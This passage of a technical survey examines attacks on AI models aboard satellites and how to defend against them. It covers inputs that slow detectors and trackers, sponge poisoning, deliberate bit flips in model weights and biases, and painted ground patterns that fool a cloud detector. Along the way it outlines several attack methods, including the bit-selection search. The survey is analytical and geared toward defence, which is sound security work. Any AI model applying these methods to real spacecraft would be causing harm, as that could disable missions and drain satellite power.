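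Gu and colleagues give a formula for how far a slow step delays a whole system. If an attack slows one step by a factor *A*, and that step normally takes a fraction *f* of the total time, the whole process slows by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1)

For example, the SlowTrack attack made the object-tracking step of a driving system 454 times slower on average, but the whole vision pipeline only 28 times slower. That fits the formula if tracking normally takes about 6% of the time. The delay matters only if it exceeds the slack before a deadline. A satellite that sorts images for the next contact window may have hours of slack, while one using a camera to approach another spacecraft may have less than a second.

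*Latency NMS Attacks* concludes that attacks on the clean-up step are "just fantasy" in their current form. The experimenters timed the step with artificial sets of boxes. On a graphics processor, no achievable number of boxes would make it exceed limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, it could take 2 seconds with the older YOLOv5, which passes on up to 25,000 boxes, but it stayed under half a second with YOLOv8, which passes on at most 8,000. The conclusion is therefore less reassuring for a spacecraft that runs an old detector and does the clean-up on a slow flight processor.

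Newer detectors avoid the clean-up step. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked three of these detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin, and the detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal. But the false detections slowed the tracker, the program that follows each object from frame to frame. With pixel changes too small to see, a pipeline using the common tracker ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and missed no deadlines. Changes four times as large slowed a pipeline with another tracker by a factor of 13.5, and it missed every deadline. A satellite that films moving objects might have a tracker to overload, but one that photographs each scene once does not.

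Models that write text, such as the one that describes images on YAM-9, are a more promising target because they produce one token at a time until they generate an end marker. An attacker can keep the model running by delaying this marker, and Gu and colleagues list altering images as one way to do so. The operator's limit on output length limits the damage. If a description normally takes 50 tokens and the limit is 500, generating the text can take at most about ten times as much computation as usual.

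Networks with early exits are another case, because they stop computing once their confidence score for an answer is high enough. Wang and colleagues built one to reduce the effect of radiation errors and tested it on the same type of payload computer that Chaohu-1 carries. It ran 8.4 to 33% faster than the ordinary network. Their tests did not involve an attacker, but attacks on other early-exit networks have removed 90 to 100% of the benefit. A similar loss here would erase roughly all the time saved, which a mission could survive if its planners had allowed enough time to run the full network.

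Attackers can also raise energy use without changing the inputs. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, tampered with a small part of training so that the finished model used more energy on every input. Gu and colleagues reported an increase of up to 57% in a chip simulator, with accuracy within three percentage points of normal. An accuracy test before upload could therefore miss the change, but measuring energy use on the flight computer would probably reveal it.

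None of these energy-latency attacks was tested on flight hardware. Gu and colleagues' comparison of thirteen attacks on perception systems includes tests on small computers, in driving simulators and on a real vehicle, but none on a spacecraft. The Jetson NX that Chen and colleagues used is the closest to flight hardware, since Chaohu-1 carries a computer from the same family. The effect on a satellite's power supply therefore has to be estimated.

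### An illustrative energy budget

Suppose mission planners allow a 10-watt accelerator to run for 10 minutes in each 95-minute orbit. Lin and colleagues estimate that a small satellite has 10 to 100 watt-hours of battery capacity available for AI.

| Running time per orbit | Energy used | Share of a 10 Wh reserve | Share of a 100 Wh reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, as planned | 1.7 Wh | 17% | 1.7% |
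| 12 minutes, then a timer cuts the power | 2.0 Wh | 20% | 2% |
| 95 minutes, the whole orbit | 15.8 Wh | 158% | 16% |

The solar panels can supply part of this energy directly, because they work for about two thirds of the orbit. The battery has to supply only the 5 watt-hours or so used during the half-hour in shadow. In sunlight, though, the accelerator takes power that would otherwise recharge the battery. If the satellite normally has 5 watt-hours to spare per orbit, running the accelerator nonstop leaves it about 9 watt-hours short per orbit. A 50 watt-hour reserve would then last a little under nine hours. With only a few contact windows a day, the battery could run down before anyone on the ground intervened. The flight software would probably enter safe mode first, which would stop the drain but also interrupt the mission's work. The same fault would cut short a drone's flight, but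 its owner could recharge it by hand.

Altered scenes are unlikely to cause a drain on this scale. If one image in a hundred takes 13 times as long to process, the total running time rises by only 12%. An attacker would have to slow the processing of every image nearly tenfold for it to fill the whole orbit. Sponge poisoning affects every image, but a 57% increase in energy use would raise the planned 1.7 watt-hours only to 2.6. Malware that keeps the accelerator busy, such as the epoch attack that Thummala and colleagues proposed, would be more effective, but it requires access to the onboard software.

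A hard time limit protects the battery in all of these cases. If the accelerator draws at most 10 watts, a 12-minute limit keeps an attacker from wasting more than a third of a watt-hour per orbit. But if every image took 13 times as long to process, the satellite would finish only about 9% of them before the timer cut the power. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends cutoffs on time or energy and acknowledges that they turn an overload into errors. Those errors are usually acceptable on a satellite, which can photograph most scenes again but cannot replace its battery.

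### Timers, caps and attack detectors

Many spacecraft already have a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer unless its software regularly signals that it is still running. Wang and colleagues note that a watchdog responds when a program hangs or crashes, but not when a network gives wrong answers. It could also miss a slow model if the software kept sending the signal while the model worked. The operator therefore needs a separate time limit on each job, preferably enforced by a chip that the payload computer cannot reprogram. After a timeout, the software should skip the image, because retrying it could let a single bad input use up every session.

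Operators can also limit the amount of work directly. Gu and colleagues stress that such a cap has to come before the computationally heavy step. A popular YOLO package keeps at most 300 detections by default, but it applies this limit after the clean-up step has compared all the boxes. The limit reduces the work for programs that use the detections but does not speed up the clean-up. Capping the number of boxes that enter the clean-up would limit its computation, but might discard real ships in a crowded harbour.

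The TrackShield defence limits the work that enters a tracker. Under the SlowTrack attack, it cut tracking time on a Jetson AGX Orin from 140 to 6.3 milliseconds per frame. It did not restore the tracker's accuracy, and its developers did not test it against an attacker who had adapted to it.

Designers can avoid much of the problem by choosing networks that do the same amount of computation for every input, but they lose the average savings from early exits. Training detectors on slowing attacks also helps. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) did this, and Gu and colleagues report that it raised the detectors' speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX.

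Another approach is to run a second program that looks for signs of attack. Bouhlal and Brust, at the German Aerospace Center, tested this on a Jetson AGX Orin with satellite images of ships, using attacks meant to cause wrong answers rather than delay. A classifier that examined image properties such as texture and frequency content caught more than 99% of the altered images. Another that used the board's power, temperature and processor load did no better than guessing. Bouhlal and Brust attribute this to background noise and a weak signal, which makes sense if the network does nearly the same work on every image. Power readings might be more useful against attacks that make the network do more work.

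Even the image-based detector could be a burden in orbit. For one attack, it wrongly flagged 14 of 3,000 normal images. If attackers altered one image in 10,000, that rate would produce about 47 false alarms for each real attack. Each classifier was also tested on the same type of attack it was trained on, so new types of attack might well be harder to catch.

Bouhlal and Brust do not report how much time or energy their detector uses. The detector has to compute edges, frequency spectra and a recompressed copy of every image within the power budget of the model it protects. TrackShield, which only monitors and limits the tracker's workload, adds 1.0 to 1.2 milliseconds per frame on the same type of board, about a third of the tracker's normal running time.

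## Radiation protection and deliberate memory faults

Energetic particles from the Sun, from outside the solar system and from the radiation belts around the Earth sometimes change the stored weights of a model in orbit. Engineers have protected spacecraft against these particles for decades, but most of the protections assume that errors occur at random. An attacker who changes weights on purpose can choose the bits that do the most harm, so the protections may not make a satellite better prepared than a server for such an attack.

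### What radiation does to a chip

A particle passing through a chip leaves a trail of electric charge. If enough charge collects in a memory cell, the stored bit flips between 0 and 1, which is called a single-event upset. It does no lasting damage, and the error disappears when software next writes to the cell. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of fault attacks, the first documented report, from 1975, covered four upsets in 17 years of satellite operation. Chips have since become denser, and one particle now more often flips several neighbouring cells at once, which is called a multi-bit upset.

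Latch-up is more dangerous to the hardware. The particle creates a small short circuit, which heats the chip until someone turns off the power. Wang, Myint and colleagues, in *Shields Up! Software Radiation Protection for Commodity Hardware in Space*, put the time before permanent damage at about five minutes. The short circuit may add as little as 0.07 amps, which is hard to notice on a processor that normally draws between 1.7 and 4.5 amps. Latch-up damaged several commercial computers on one of the team's small satellites and left the whole satellite useless.

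Total dose is the radiation a part absorbs over its lifetime, which gradually wears out its transistors. It limits how long a mission can last, but the damage isn't specific to particular bits. Lange and colleagues cite a test suggesting that Nvidia's Jetson Nano would last at most two years in low Earth orbit.

Upsets matter most for a model's weights, and their frequency depends on the orbit, the Sun and the chip. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes an AI accelerator for satellites, gives rates per bit per day. For an image classifier that occupies 93 million bits, or about 12 megabytes, they work out as follows:

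| Conditions | Upsets per bit per day | Upsets in the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One every three weeks |
| Geostationary orbit, quiet Sun | 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ | One every two days or so |
| Geostationary orbit, extreme solar event | Up to 10⁻² | About 11 per second |

These figures are only a rough guide. Wang, Myint and colleagues give an upset rate for sea level and say the rate in space is 700,000 times higher. Together, these imply about 150 upsets a day in the same classifier. Because the estimates differ so much, an operator has to measure the rate on the chips that will fly.

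### What the protections cover

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits beside the data, commonly 8 for every 64 data bits. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, a unique combination of these checks fails, so the hardware can find that bit and flip it back. If two bits flip in the same 64-bit word, the hardware detects an error but can't locate it. Three flips can produce the same pattern of failed checks as a single flip elsewhere, and the hardware may flip a bit that was right.

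Scrubbing reads through the memory at regular intervals and repairs single bit flips before a second one occurs in the same word. Triple redundancy protects the computation by running a program three times, or on three processors, and taking the majority answer.

| Protection | Random errors it handles | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One flip per word repaired, two detected | Some larger groups of flips; errors in circuits without check bits |
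| Scrubbing | Single flips that would otherwise build up | Groups of flips that arrive between two passes |
| Triple redundancy | A wrong result in one of the three runs | Errors in data that all three runs share |
| Current monitor with a power switch | Latch-up | Upsets |
| Radiation-hardened chips | Most upsets and latch-ups; slower wear | Rare errors, at the price of much lower speed |

Hardened computers have a good record. Data Device Corporation, which built the computers on ESA's Gaia satellite, reports that they corrected every upset it analysed, with no effect on the mission.

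Wang, Myint and colleagues note that commercial chips usually correct errors in storage and often in main memory, but usually not in caches (small, fast memories beside the processor) or arithmetic circuits. Three runs of a program that read the same damaged data from a shared cache will all give the same wrong answer. The team's software, Radshield, prevents this by keeping the runs from sharing unprotected data. For neural networks, it gives each run its own copy of the weights. The team injected random bit flips into an image-processing program 20 times. Without protection, the program failed visibly 9 times and gave a wrong result with no warning 3 times. With Radshield, it failed visibly once and never gave a wrong result without warning.

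Operators accept these gaps for speed. Perseverance has both a hardened processor and a Snapdragon 801, a phone chip. With Radshield running, the Snapdragon's program for locating the rover takes 26% as long as the hardened version. *Space RadSim* (2025) examined 381 small-satellite designs and describes a shift from specialised radiation-resistant hardware to cheaper commercial parts.

The hardened computer in such a pair supervises the commercial chip and can cut its power, restart it and reload its software. Like a watchdog timer, though, it may miss a corrupted model that keeps running on time.

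### Random flips and chosen flips

How much one flip matters depends on how the computer stores the number. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits, called the mantissa, for the digits. Its value is

± m × 2^(E − 127)

where *m* lies between 1 and 2, and *E* is the whole number in the exponent bits. Flipping the exponent bit that stands for 32 multiplies or divides the value by 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Lange and colleagues give an example in which one such flip turns 12.38 into about 53 billion.

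Many onboard models use 8-bit integers instead. If *b*₇ to *b*₀ are the bits and Δ is the size of one step, the weight is

Δ × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + b₀)

One bit flip moves this weight by at most 128 steps. Designers usually set the step size Δ so that the largest weight in a layer is 127 steps from zero, so the flip changes a weight by at most about the size of that largest weight.

Lange and colleagues tested random bit flips on three cloud-detection networks that stored their weights as floating-point numbers. In each of a network's 44 layers, they flipped one random bit of a chosen kind (exponent, mantissa or sign) and measured the accuracy on 50 satellite images. They repeated this 50 times, for 19,800 flips in all. Most had a negligible effect on the average accuracy of 91%. Exponent flips in the first and last layers did the most damage, sign flips mattered a little in the first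 layers, and some mantissa flips improved the results.

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) deliberately chose which bits to flip in the weights of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. The weights were stored as 8-bit integers. Flipping 100 random bits lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing at random among its 1,000 categories.

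The search resembles the gradient method for altering images, but it changes the stored weights. It computes how much flipping each bit would raise the model's loss on a sample of images. It then tests the highest-ranked bit in each layer, keeps the one flip that raises the loss most, and repeats the process. The attacker needs the weights and some sample images but not the correct labels, because the model's original answers can replace them.

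Radiation is very unlikely to flip such a combination of bits by chance. There are about 6 × 10⁹³ ways to pick 13 bits out of 93 million. Many other sets would presumably ruin the model too, but the test with 100 random flips suggests they are a tiny share of the total.

Radiation protection still offers some protection against an attacker. If the 13 bits lay in 13 different words, error-correcting memory would repair each of them the next time the computer read it. The attacker would have to flip more bits in the same words to get past the check bits. Two random flips in the classifier have about a one in 1.5 million chance of sharing a 64-bit word, but an attacker with enough control can put three in one word. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, note that other researchers have deliberately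 flipped bits in error-correcting memory.

Confusing random bit flips with deliberate ones can also exaggerate the danger from radiation. Wang, Myint and colleagues write that a single upset can cut a model's accuracy from 85% to 10%. They cite DeepHammer for this, but that attack selects which bits to flip, so its results are weak evidence of the damage a random particle is likely to do.

### Attacks without the weights

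CoarseHammer, an attack developed by Abumandour and colleagues, works even if the operator keeps the weights secret. Models with 8-bit weights still store a few numbers more precisely, including the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its results. A bias usually takes 32 bits, so one flip can move it by up to about two billion of its own steps, compared with at most 128 for a weight.

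In ResNet-18, a random flip among these high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a random flip among the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero. The attacker therefore needs to know the biases' locations, which depend on the network's structure, but not their values. In simulations where every chosen flip succeeded, the attack reduced ten models to guessing in 81.5 to 100% of runs. The median number of flips in a successful run varied by model but never exceeded 24. Retraining the model during the attack changed the weights but left the biases in the same places, and four of six image and audio networks still failed in every run.

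Small networks, which suit satellites, have a larger share of their bits in biases. The smallest in the study, a speech recogniser with 22,600 parameters, kept 9.7% of its bits at high precision. Up to 64 random flips across all its bits reduced it to guessing in a third of runs. But the network occupies only about 200,000 bits. At the rate *Safe-NEureka* gives for low Earth orbit, radiation would flip one about every 27 years, so the network's fragility would matter mainly in a deliberate attack.

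The same contrast between random and targeted changes appears in images. Lange and colleagues simulated radiation damage to camera sensors and found that scattered bright pixels had a fairly mild effect on their cloud detectors, although targeted attacks on other networks have worked by changing a single pixel. They conclude that radiation faults and adversarial examples need different treatment. Adversarial training can lower a model's normal accuracy, and protection against random noise may not justify that loss.

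### Who could cause faults in orbit

Deliberate memory faults would mainly interest an attacker who can't simply upload a new model, or one who wants the damage to look accidental.

An attacker might flip bits by running a program on the same computer as the model. Repeatedly reading certain rows of ordinary memory can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. Abumandour and colleagues used it on an Intel server, from a program with no special privileges. Within about half a minute, the attack cut the typical accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 from 96.1% to 13.4%. Satellites increasingly offer similar conditions. According to *Orbital Shield*, new satellites tend to serve several users at once, whereas older ones served a single mission. An attacker would still need flight memory that is prone to Rowhammer and enough running time to exploit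 it.

*Logical Maneuvers* (Dana, Monfared and Tajik, 2025) considers a satellite that carries equipment from several vendors. A payload containing malware or a malicious component could disturb the others through shared power lines, data connections or electromagnetic pulses inside the enclosure. The attacker might get in through a supplier. *SpyChain* (Vanlyssel, Sobrados and colleagues, 2025) points out that auxiliary commercial components often get less scrutiny than flight software.

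These disturbances would be hard to aim. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) studied electromagnetic pulses on the Myriad X, a commercial AI chip from the same family as the one that ran the cloud filter on Φ-Sat-1. It explains that a pulse can corrupt whatever data is moving through the chip or make the chip lose its place in the program, and that simulated weight flips can't reproduce these effects. An attacker trying to flip 13 particular bits might well crash the chip instead.

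A powerful laser, a microwave weapon or a nuclear explosion could damage electronics from outside the satellite, but with even less control over individual bits. SPARTA's *Trigger Single Event Upset* (2022) adds that an attacker could time other operations to coincide with natural peaks in radiation, and calls the technique "probabilistic". These methods may be enough to disrupt a satellite, but they give an attacker no practical way to carry out the search that Rakin and colleagues describe.

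The laser experiment in *Logical Maneuvers* tested a defence against such faults. Dana and colleagues built a processor on a commercial reprogrammable chip and added sensors that measure small changes in signal timing. When they aimed a low-power laser at the back of the chip, the sensors detected the beam before it caused any error. Raising the power permanently damaged part of the chip and crashed the processor, which the team restored by rebuilding the same circuit on an undamaged area. The sensors took up 64 of the chip's basic logic units, compared with 15,359 for the processor system.

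The experiment used an ordinary computer in place of the hardened controller, and it did not include a machine-learning model or try to flip chosen bits. Dana and colleagues also assume that error correction and scrubbing handle faults in memory, where a model's weights would be stored. Their results are therefore evidence about detecting and surviving damage, not about protecting weights.

None of these studies corrupted a model on space-grade hardware with chosen bit flips. Rakin and colleagues simulated their flips, and the attack on the Intel server came closest to a complete demonstration. This kind of attack is general-purpose by the data-centre test because it already works on a server. Sharing a satellite with an untrusted payload and being able to blame the damage on radiation are more specific to spacecraft.

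### Telling an attack from an accident

SPARTA's *Cause bit flip on memory via single event upsets* warns that radiation errors "may mimic malicious tampering". Engineers who expect upsets may also mistake tampering for radiation errors, reload a corrupted model and look no further. How well an attacker could hide this way depends on how many bits they flip and what the satellite records.

At the rate in *Safe-NEureka*, the 93-million-bit classifier in low Earth orbit would take about nine months to accumulate 13 natural flips, so 13 in one afternoon without a solar storm would be suspicious. At the rate that *Shields Up!* implies, it would take only about two hours. The number of flips is therefore useful evidence only if the operator knows the normal rate for that chip.

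The location of the flips may be more informative. Suppose that 0.2% of the model's bits are in biases, the smallest share among the image and audio networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested. If four particles each flipped a random bit, the chance that all four would hit biases is about 1 in 60 billion. Flips in adjacent cells should count as one event in this calculation, because a single particle can cause them.

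A single flip is much easier to pass off as an accident. At the lower rate, radiation would hit a bias in this model about once in 29 years on one satellite, but about every 11 days across a fleet of 1,000 identical satellites. An attacker who needs only one flip on one satellite in a large fleet could probably hide it among the natural errors.

Other telemetry could help to separate the two:

| What to record | Expected from radiation | Expected from an attack |
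|---|---|---|
| Time and orbital position of each error | More errors in radiation belts and solar storms | No such pattern, unless the attacker waits for one |
| Memory addresses | Spread across all memory | Concentrated in the model |
| Errors on other computers on board | Rise at the same times | Often unchanged |
| Errors after a reload | Rarely in the same places | Return while the attacker still has access |
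| Running programs and payload power use | No consistent link | Errors coincide with one program or payload |

None of these signs is conclusive, because a faulty memory cell can also fail repeatedly in the same place, and a malicious payload might disturb several computers at once. Together, though, the signs make a long or repeated attack hard to disguise.

Many satellites may not record enough detail to apply these methods. Wang, Myint and colleagues report that on one Mars rover computer without their software, they could detect upsets only by finding mismatched checksums after the data reached the ground. Running a computation three times and voting on the result reveals a disagreement almost immediately. A hardened monitoring chip also helped the team trace the loss of their small satellite to latch-up, because it showed that everything except the commercial computer still worked.

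The satellite must respond before the diagnosis is complete. SPARTA recommends connecting memory-error detection to both fault management and cyber defence, so that the satellite can isolate suspect data on its own. It also warns that an attacker might cause faults to push a spacecraft into a recovery mode that accepts a wider range of commands. Recovery modes should therefore keep authentication and encryption on.

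### Checking and restoring the model

Operators can detect changed weights by storing a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole model file, and recalculating it regularly. If the checksum is simply the sum of all the weights, an attacker can raise one weight and lower another by the same amount without changing the total. A cryptographic hash makes it practically impossible to find changes that preserve the result. The reference value should be stored in the hardened controller, where programs on the payload computer can't alter it.

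The check also has to include the biases. Abumandour and colleagues found that most defences against bit-flip attacks protect only the weights, and some check only the bits that earlier attacks tended to target. Hashing everything is quick for models of this size. A computer hashing 100 megabytes per second would check the 12-megabyte classifier in about 0.12 seconds, so it could run the check before and after each batch of images and withhold the results if the second check failed.

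A hash of the stored model can't detect an error in the circuits that do the calculations. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025) simulates such faults inside an 8-bit AI accelerator. Repeating the calculation can catch them, but uses a lot of energy. If each run has its own copy of the weights, as in Radshield, an attacker also has to corrupt at least two copies to change the majority answer.

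Range limits reject or cut off implausibly large values. They suit accidental errors like the jump from 12 to 53 billion. However, limits on each layer's output did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on the six image and audio networks. An 8-bit network already cuts off its values at nearly the same limits, and a corrupted bias can hold a result at the maximum without exceeding it. Stricter limits substantially lowered the attack's success rate on only one network, ResNet-50, from 89.8% to 66.5%.

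If a check fails, the controller can reload the model from a protected copy. This repairs flipped bits whether radiation or an attacker caused them. If the model is small, the copy can be stored on board so the satellite doesn't have to wait for a contact window. The copy and the software that loads it must also be trustworthy. Torres, Govotski and colleagues found that commercial systems often support secure boot and updates, but can be too inflexible for a particular mission without expensive additions.

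Reloading the model doesn't remove the attacker. On the Intel server, the attack could start again each time the model loaded, so a satellite that only reloaded might get less than a minute of correct results. After a second failure, the controller should also stop other users' programs or switch off a suspect payload. Keeping each program's data in physically separate memory would prevent Rowhammer attacks between programs. Abumandour and colleagues cite one such system that uses 7.2% more memory on average, and another that can use up to half of the memory.

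Protecting satellite software against hacking can make radiation faults more likely to cause errors. *Space RadSim* added standard security protections to satellite firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware, and then simulated more than 21 billion faults. Some protections barely changed the firmware's tolerance of faults, but others raised the probability of an error by up to 19%. The study did not include machine-learning models, so engineers who add checks to an onboard model would need to repeat the fault tests on the finished software.

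## Earth images as a route to the model

A physical attack on an Earth-observation satellite does not require access to its computers, unlike flipping bits or uploading malware. Outsiders can work out from the satellite's orbit when it will pass over land they own or can reach, and prepare the scene it will photograph.

Attackers who alter the scene on the ground have much less control over the image than they would with malware in the payload computer or false image data sent by radio. A pattern on the ground has to be large enough for the camera to resolve, and its colours have to come from real materials. Some attacks that look physical would still require changing the image file. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, blends realistic computer-generated fog into satellite images to fool a classifier, but nobody can arrange real fog in a chosen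 pattern. Research on physical attacks on satellite images goes back at least to *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), which simulated them digitally, and most later work has also used simulation.

### Paint that a detector takes for cloud

In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021), Du, Law and colleagues designed a painted surface to make an onboard filter reject clear images as cloudy. They used the published description of Φ-Sat-1's cloud detector to build a copy, which had about 1.3 million weights and labelled 95% of its test images correctly. Like the original, it used three of the 13 bands that Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites record: blue, near-infrared, and a shorter-wavelength blue band meant for studying coasts and airborne particles. It gave each image a single label, meant to be "cloudy" if clouds covered at least 70% of the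 scene.

The pattern was a grid of 100 by 100 pixels. To keep its colours realistic, the team measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light and allowed only mixtures of them. If *c*₁ to *c*₈₀ are the paints' brightness values in the 13 bands, each pixel of the pattern is

p = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₈₀c₈₀

where the shares *w* are positive and add up to 1. The team then used the detector's gradient to adjust the shares. They did this over 2,000 clear scenes, with the pattern at random positions and angles, so that it would not depend on one particular background.

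The team optimised the pattern to make the detector classify it as cloud with high confidence, to keep each pixel close to one of the 80 paints so that painters would need little mixing, and to blend into hills or desert in visible light. These aims compete because each one restricts the colours available for the others. Camouflage is possible because the detector and the human eye mostly use different bands. Of the detector's three bands, the team matched only ordinary blue to the surroundings, so the pattern could be bright in near-infrared without looking bright to a person.

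The team tested the patterns by inserting them into 400 other clear scenes:

| Requirements on the pattern | Clear scenes labelled correctly | Average confidence in "cloudy" |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Resemble cloud, any colours | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Resemble cloud, paint mixtures only | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| As above, and close to single paints | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| As above, and blend into hills | 0.28 | 0.70 |
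| As above, but blend into desert | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The score without a pattern was 1.00 because the team had kept only scenes that the detector already labelled "not cloudy". Even with all three requirements, the desert pattern made the detector reject 63% of these scenes.

The pattern filled less than 4% of each image, far below the 70% cloud cover at which an image should count as cloudy. The network's structure may explain why such a small pattern could fool it. According to *CloudScout* (2020), which describes the original detector, each of the network's filters passes on only its strongest response from anywhere in the image, so a small area can outweigh the rest. A detector that labels each pixel and counts the cloudy ones might be harder to fool. Mislabelling the whole pattern as cloud would add less than four percentage points to the total, unless the pattern also changed the labels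 of surrounding pixels. The newer detector on Φ-Sat-2 reports how clouds are distributed, according to ESA's *AI for cloud detection*, but Du and colleagues did not test a detector of that kind.

At 20 metres per pixel, the pattern would cover 4 square kilometres. Splitting the same area into four smaller squares worked much less well. The detector labelled 19% of scenes correctly with the single large pattern, 62% with the four squares close together, and 87% with them spread out. Du and colleagues point out that some airports and solar farms are larger than 4 square kilometres, but they could not afford to build the pattern or arrange for a satellite to photograph it, so they ran no physical tests.

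They also did not test the pattern on the network that flew, whose weights would differ from their copy's, or compare it with plain white paint. Bright ground can fool a cloud detector even without an optimised pattern. In Thales Alenia Space's *Onboard real time Machine Learning based cloud detection* (2020), a detector mistook more than 10% of the clear pixels in a desert scene for cloud. The company attributed this to a small training set that contained no such landscape.

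### Extra bands

Du and colleagues then changed the detector and optimised a new, uncamouflaged pattern against each version. Giving the detector all 13 bands raised its accuracy under attack from 0.19 to 0.96. Doubling the number of weights raised it only to 0.38 with wider layers and 0.25 with more layers. The extra bands probably helped more because paint can resemble cloud fairly easily in three bands, but few mixtures resemble it in all 13.

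The original detector used only three of the camera's bands because the software for its processor accepted no more. The attack exploits a weakness that came partly from the limits of small onboard computers. More recent designs have fewer such limits. *Fast-SEnSeI* (2025), a lightweight cloud detector for onboard use, worked best with all ten of the Sentinel-2 bands provided, so extra bands can also improve ordinary accuracy.

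How well this defence would work on another satellite depends on which bands its camera records. Sentinel-2, for example, records longer infrared wavelengths than Φ-Sat-2's seven colour bands do. Adding bands that closely resemble one another may achieve little. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025), an attacker's changes to images with hundreds of narrow bands can spread from one band to the next because the bands are strongly correlated. An attacker could also use materials other than paint. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes patches made from industrial materials, chosen for both their colour and the heat they give off, to fool visible and infrared cameras at the same time. Although this is not a satellite attack, it suggests that defenders should test extra bands against other materials as well as the 80 house paints.

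### Images that never reach the ground

A successful attack on an onboard filter also leaves operators without the evidence, because the satellite never sends down the rejected image. This problem is specific to spacecraft, since a data centre would still have the mislabelled image in its archive and a drone can bring all its images home on its memory card.

The designers of the original detector knew that it could discard good images, and required it to reject no more than 1.2% of clear ones. But an attack at a single site would barely change this average. If a satellite photographs 1,000 clear scenes and the detector rejects one because of a painted field, the error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. AIwire (2020) reported that early in the mission, Φ-Sat-1 saved every image along with the filter's decision so that researchers could compare them. These checks would not reveal a pattern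 that someone painted after they ended.

A simple remedy is to keep sending down a random sample of the rejected images. If the operator samples a share *q* of them, the chance of seeing at least one of *n* wrongly rejected images is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of images are sampled at random, the chance that the sample includes the painted site is 5% after one pass, about 51% after 14 passes and 90% after 45. Random sampling would probably expose a permanent pattern eventually, but it would usually miss one left in place for a single day.

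Sampling also takes up space on the radio link. Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Orbit-AWARE*, simulated a satellite choosing among 577 images taken after a California wildfire. Of these, 130 showed badly damaged buildings, and the link could carry only 58 images. Following the filter's ranking delivered 32 of the 130. Reserving a fixed share of the link for sampling reduced that to 28. A system that increased sampling when the ranking began to look unreliable, and then chose images more carefully, delivered 40. The simulation had no attacker. Geng and colleagues arranged the images so that the filter's ranking steadily got worse, which may make early warning look more useful than it would be against an attack on one site.

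The filter's decisions can also be checked against weather records, which requires less downlinked data. Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, tried this in orbit. Their satellite could send only about 1 megabyte a day, and a full image took 6 to 7 megabytes, so it sent the cloud detector's score with the time and place of each photograph. The team then looked up the cloud cover in a weather archive. For the 27 of 128 images where the records showed patchy cloud, a person examined a 500-kilobyte thumbnail instead.

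The ten images where the detector and the labels disagreed most were all clear scenes that the detector had called cloudy, which is the error a painted pattern is meant to cause. But the test had no attacker, and the detector made many errors anyway because it was little better than chance at separating clear scenes from cloudy ones. The weather check also covered an area two degrees of latitude across, or about 220 kilometres, so it could not show whether a small site was clear on a partly cloudy day. Scores take up so little data that the satellite could still send one for every rejected image, and operators could limit thumbnails to the doubtful ones. The satellite would have to store rejected images until the ground replied.

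Object-detection filters can lose evidence in the same way. *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* (2026) describes software that finds ships, fires or clouds and sends down maps or lists of detections instead of full scenes. If the model misses a ship, its output may look the same as it would for an empty sea. Random samples should therefore include scenes where the model found nothing.

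### Printed patterns seen from above

An earlier experiment did test physical patterns, though from a much lower height. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) targeted a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars in overhead images. The team printed patterns of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for car roofs, and strips 3.2 metres long to lay on the ground around a car. They filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres.

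The patterns reduced the detector's average confidence score for a car to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on conditions. In the car park, the score fell to 21% of normal for a blue car in the shade, but only to 75% for a white car in the sun.

Outdoor tests also reversed the ranking of the strips and the roof pattern. When the team digitally inserted the patterns into images of a side street, the strips lowered confidence by 81% and the roof pattern by 71%. Outdoors, on the white car parked in the sun, the roof pattern lowered confidence by 71% and the strips by 25%. The cloud attack has only been tested digitally, so its success rates could change just as much outdoors.

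Part of the effect on car detection comes from covering the roof with any busy pattern, even a random one. In the digital car-park test, a random roof pattern lowered confidence by 51%, compared with 88% for an optimised one. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured average precision, which combines missed and false detections. A random roof pattern cut it from 56% to 20%, about 70% of the reduction achieved by optimised patterns, which cut it to between 4% and 6%. Woo and Lee's physical tests have the same frame totals and scores as the 2021 study, so they are not independent evidence that the attack works outdoors.

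### Ships and fires

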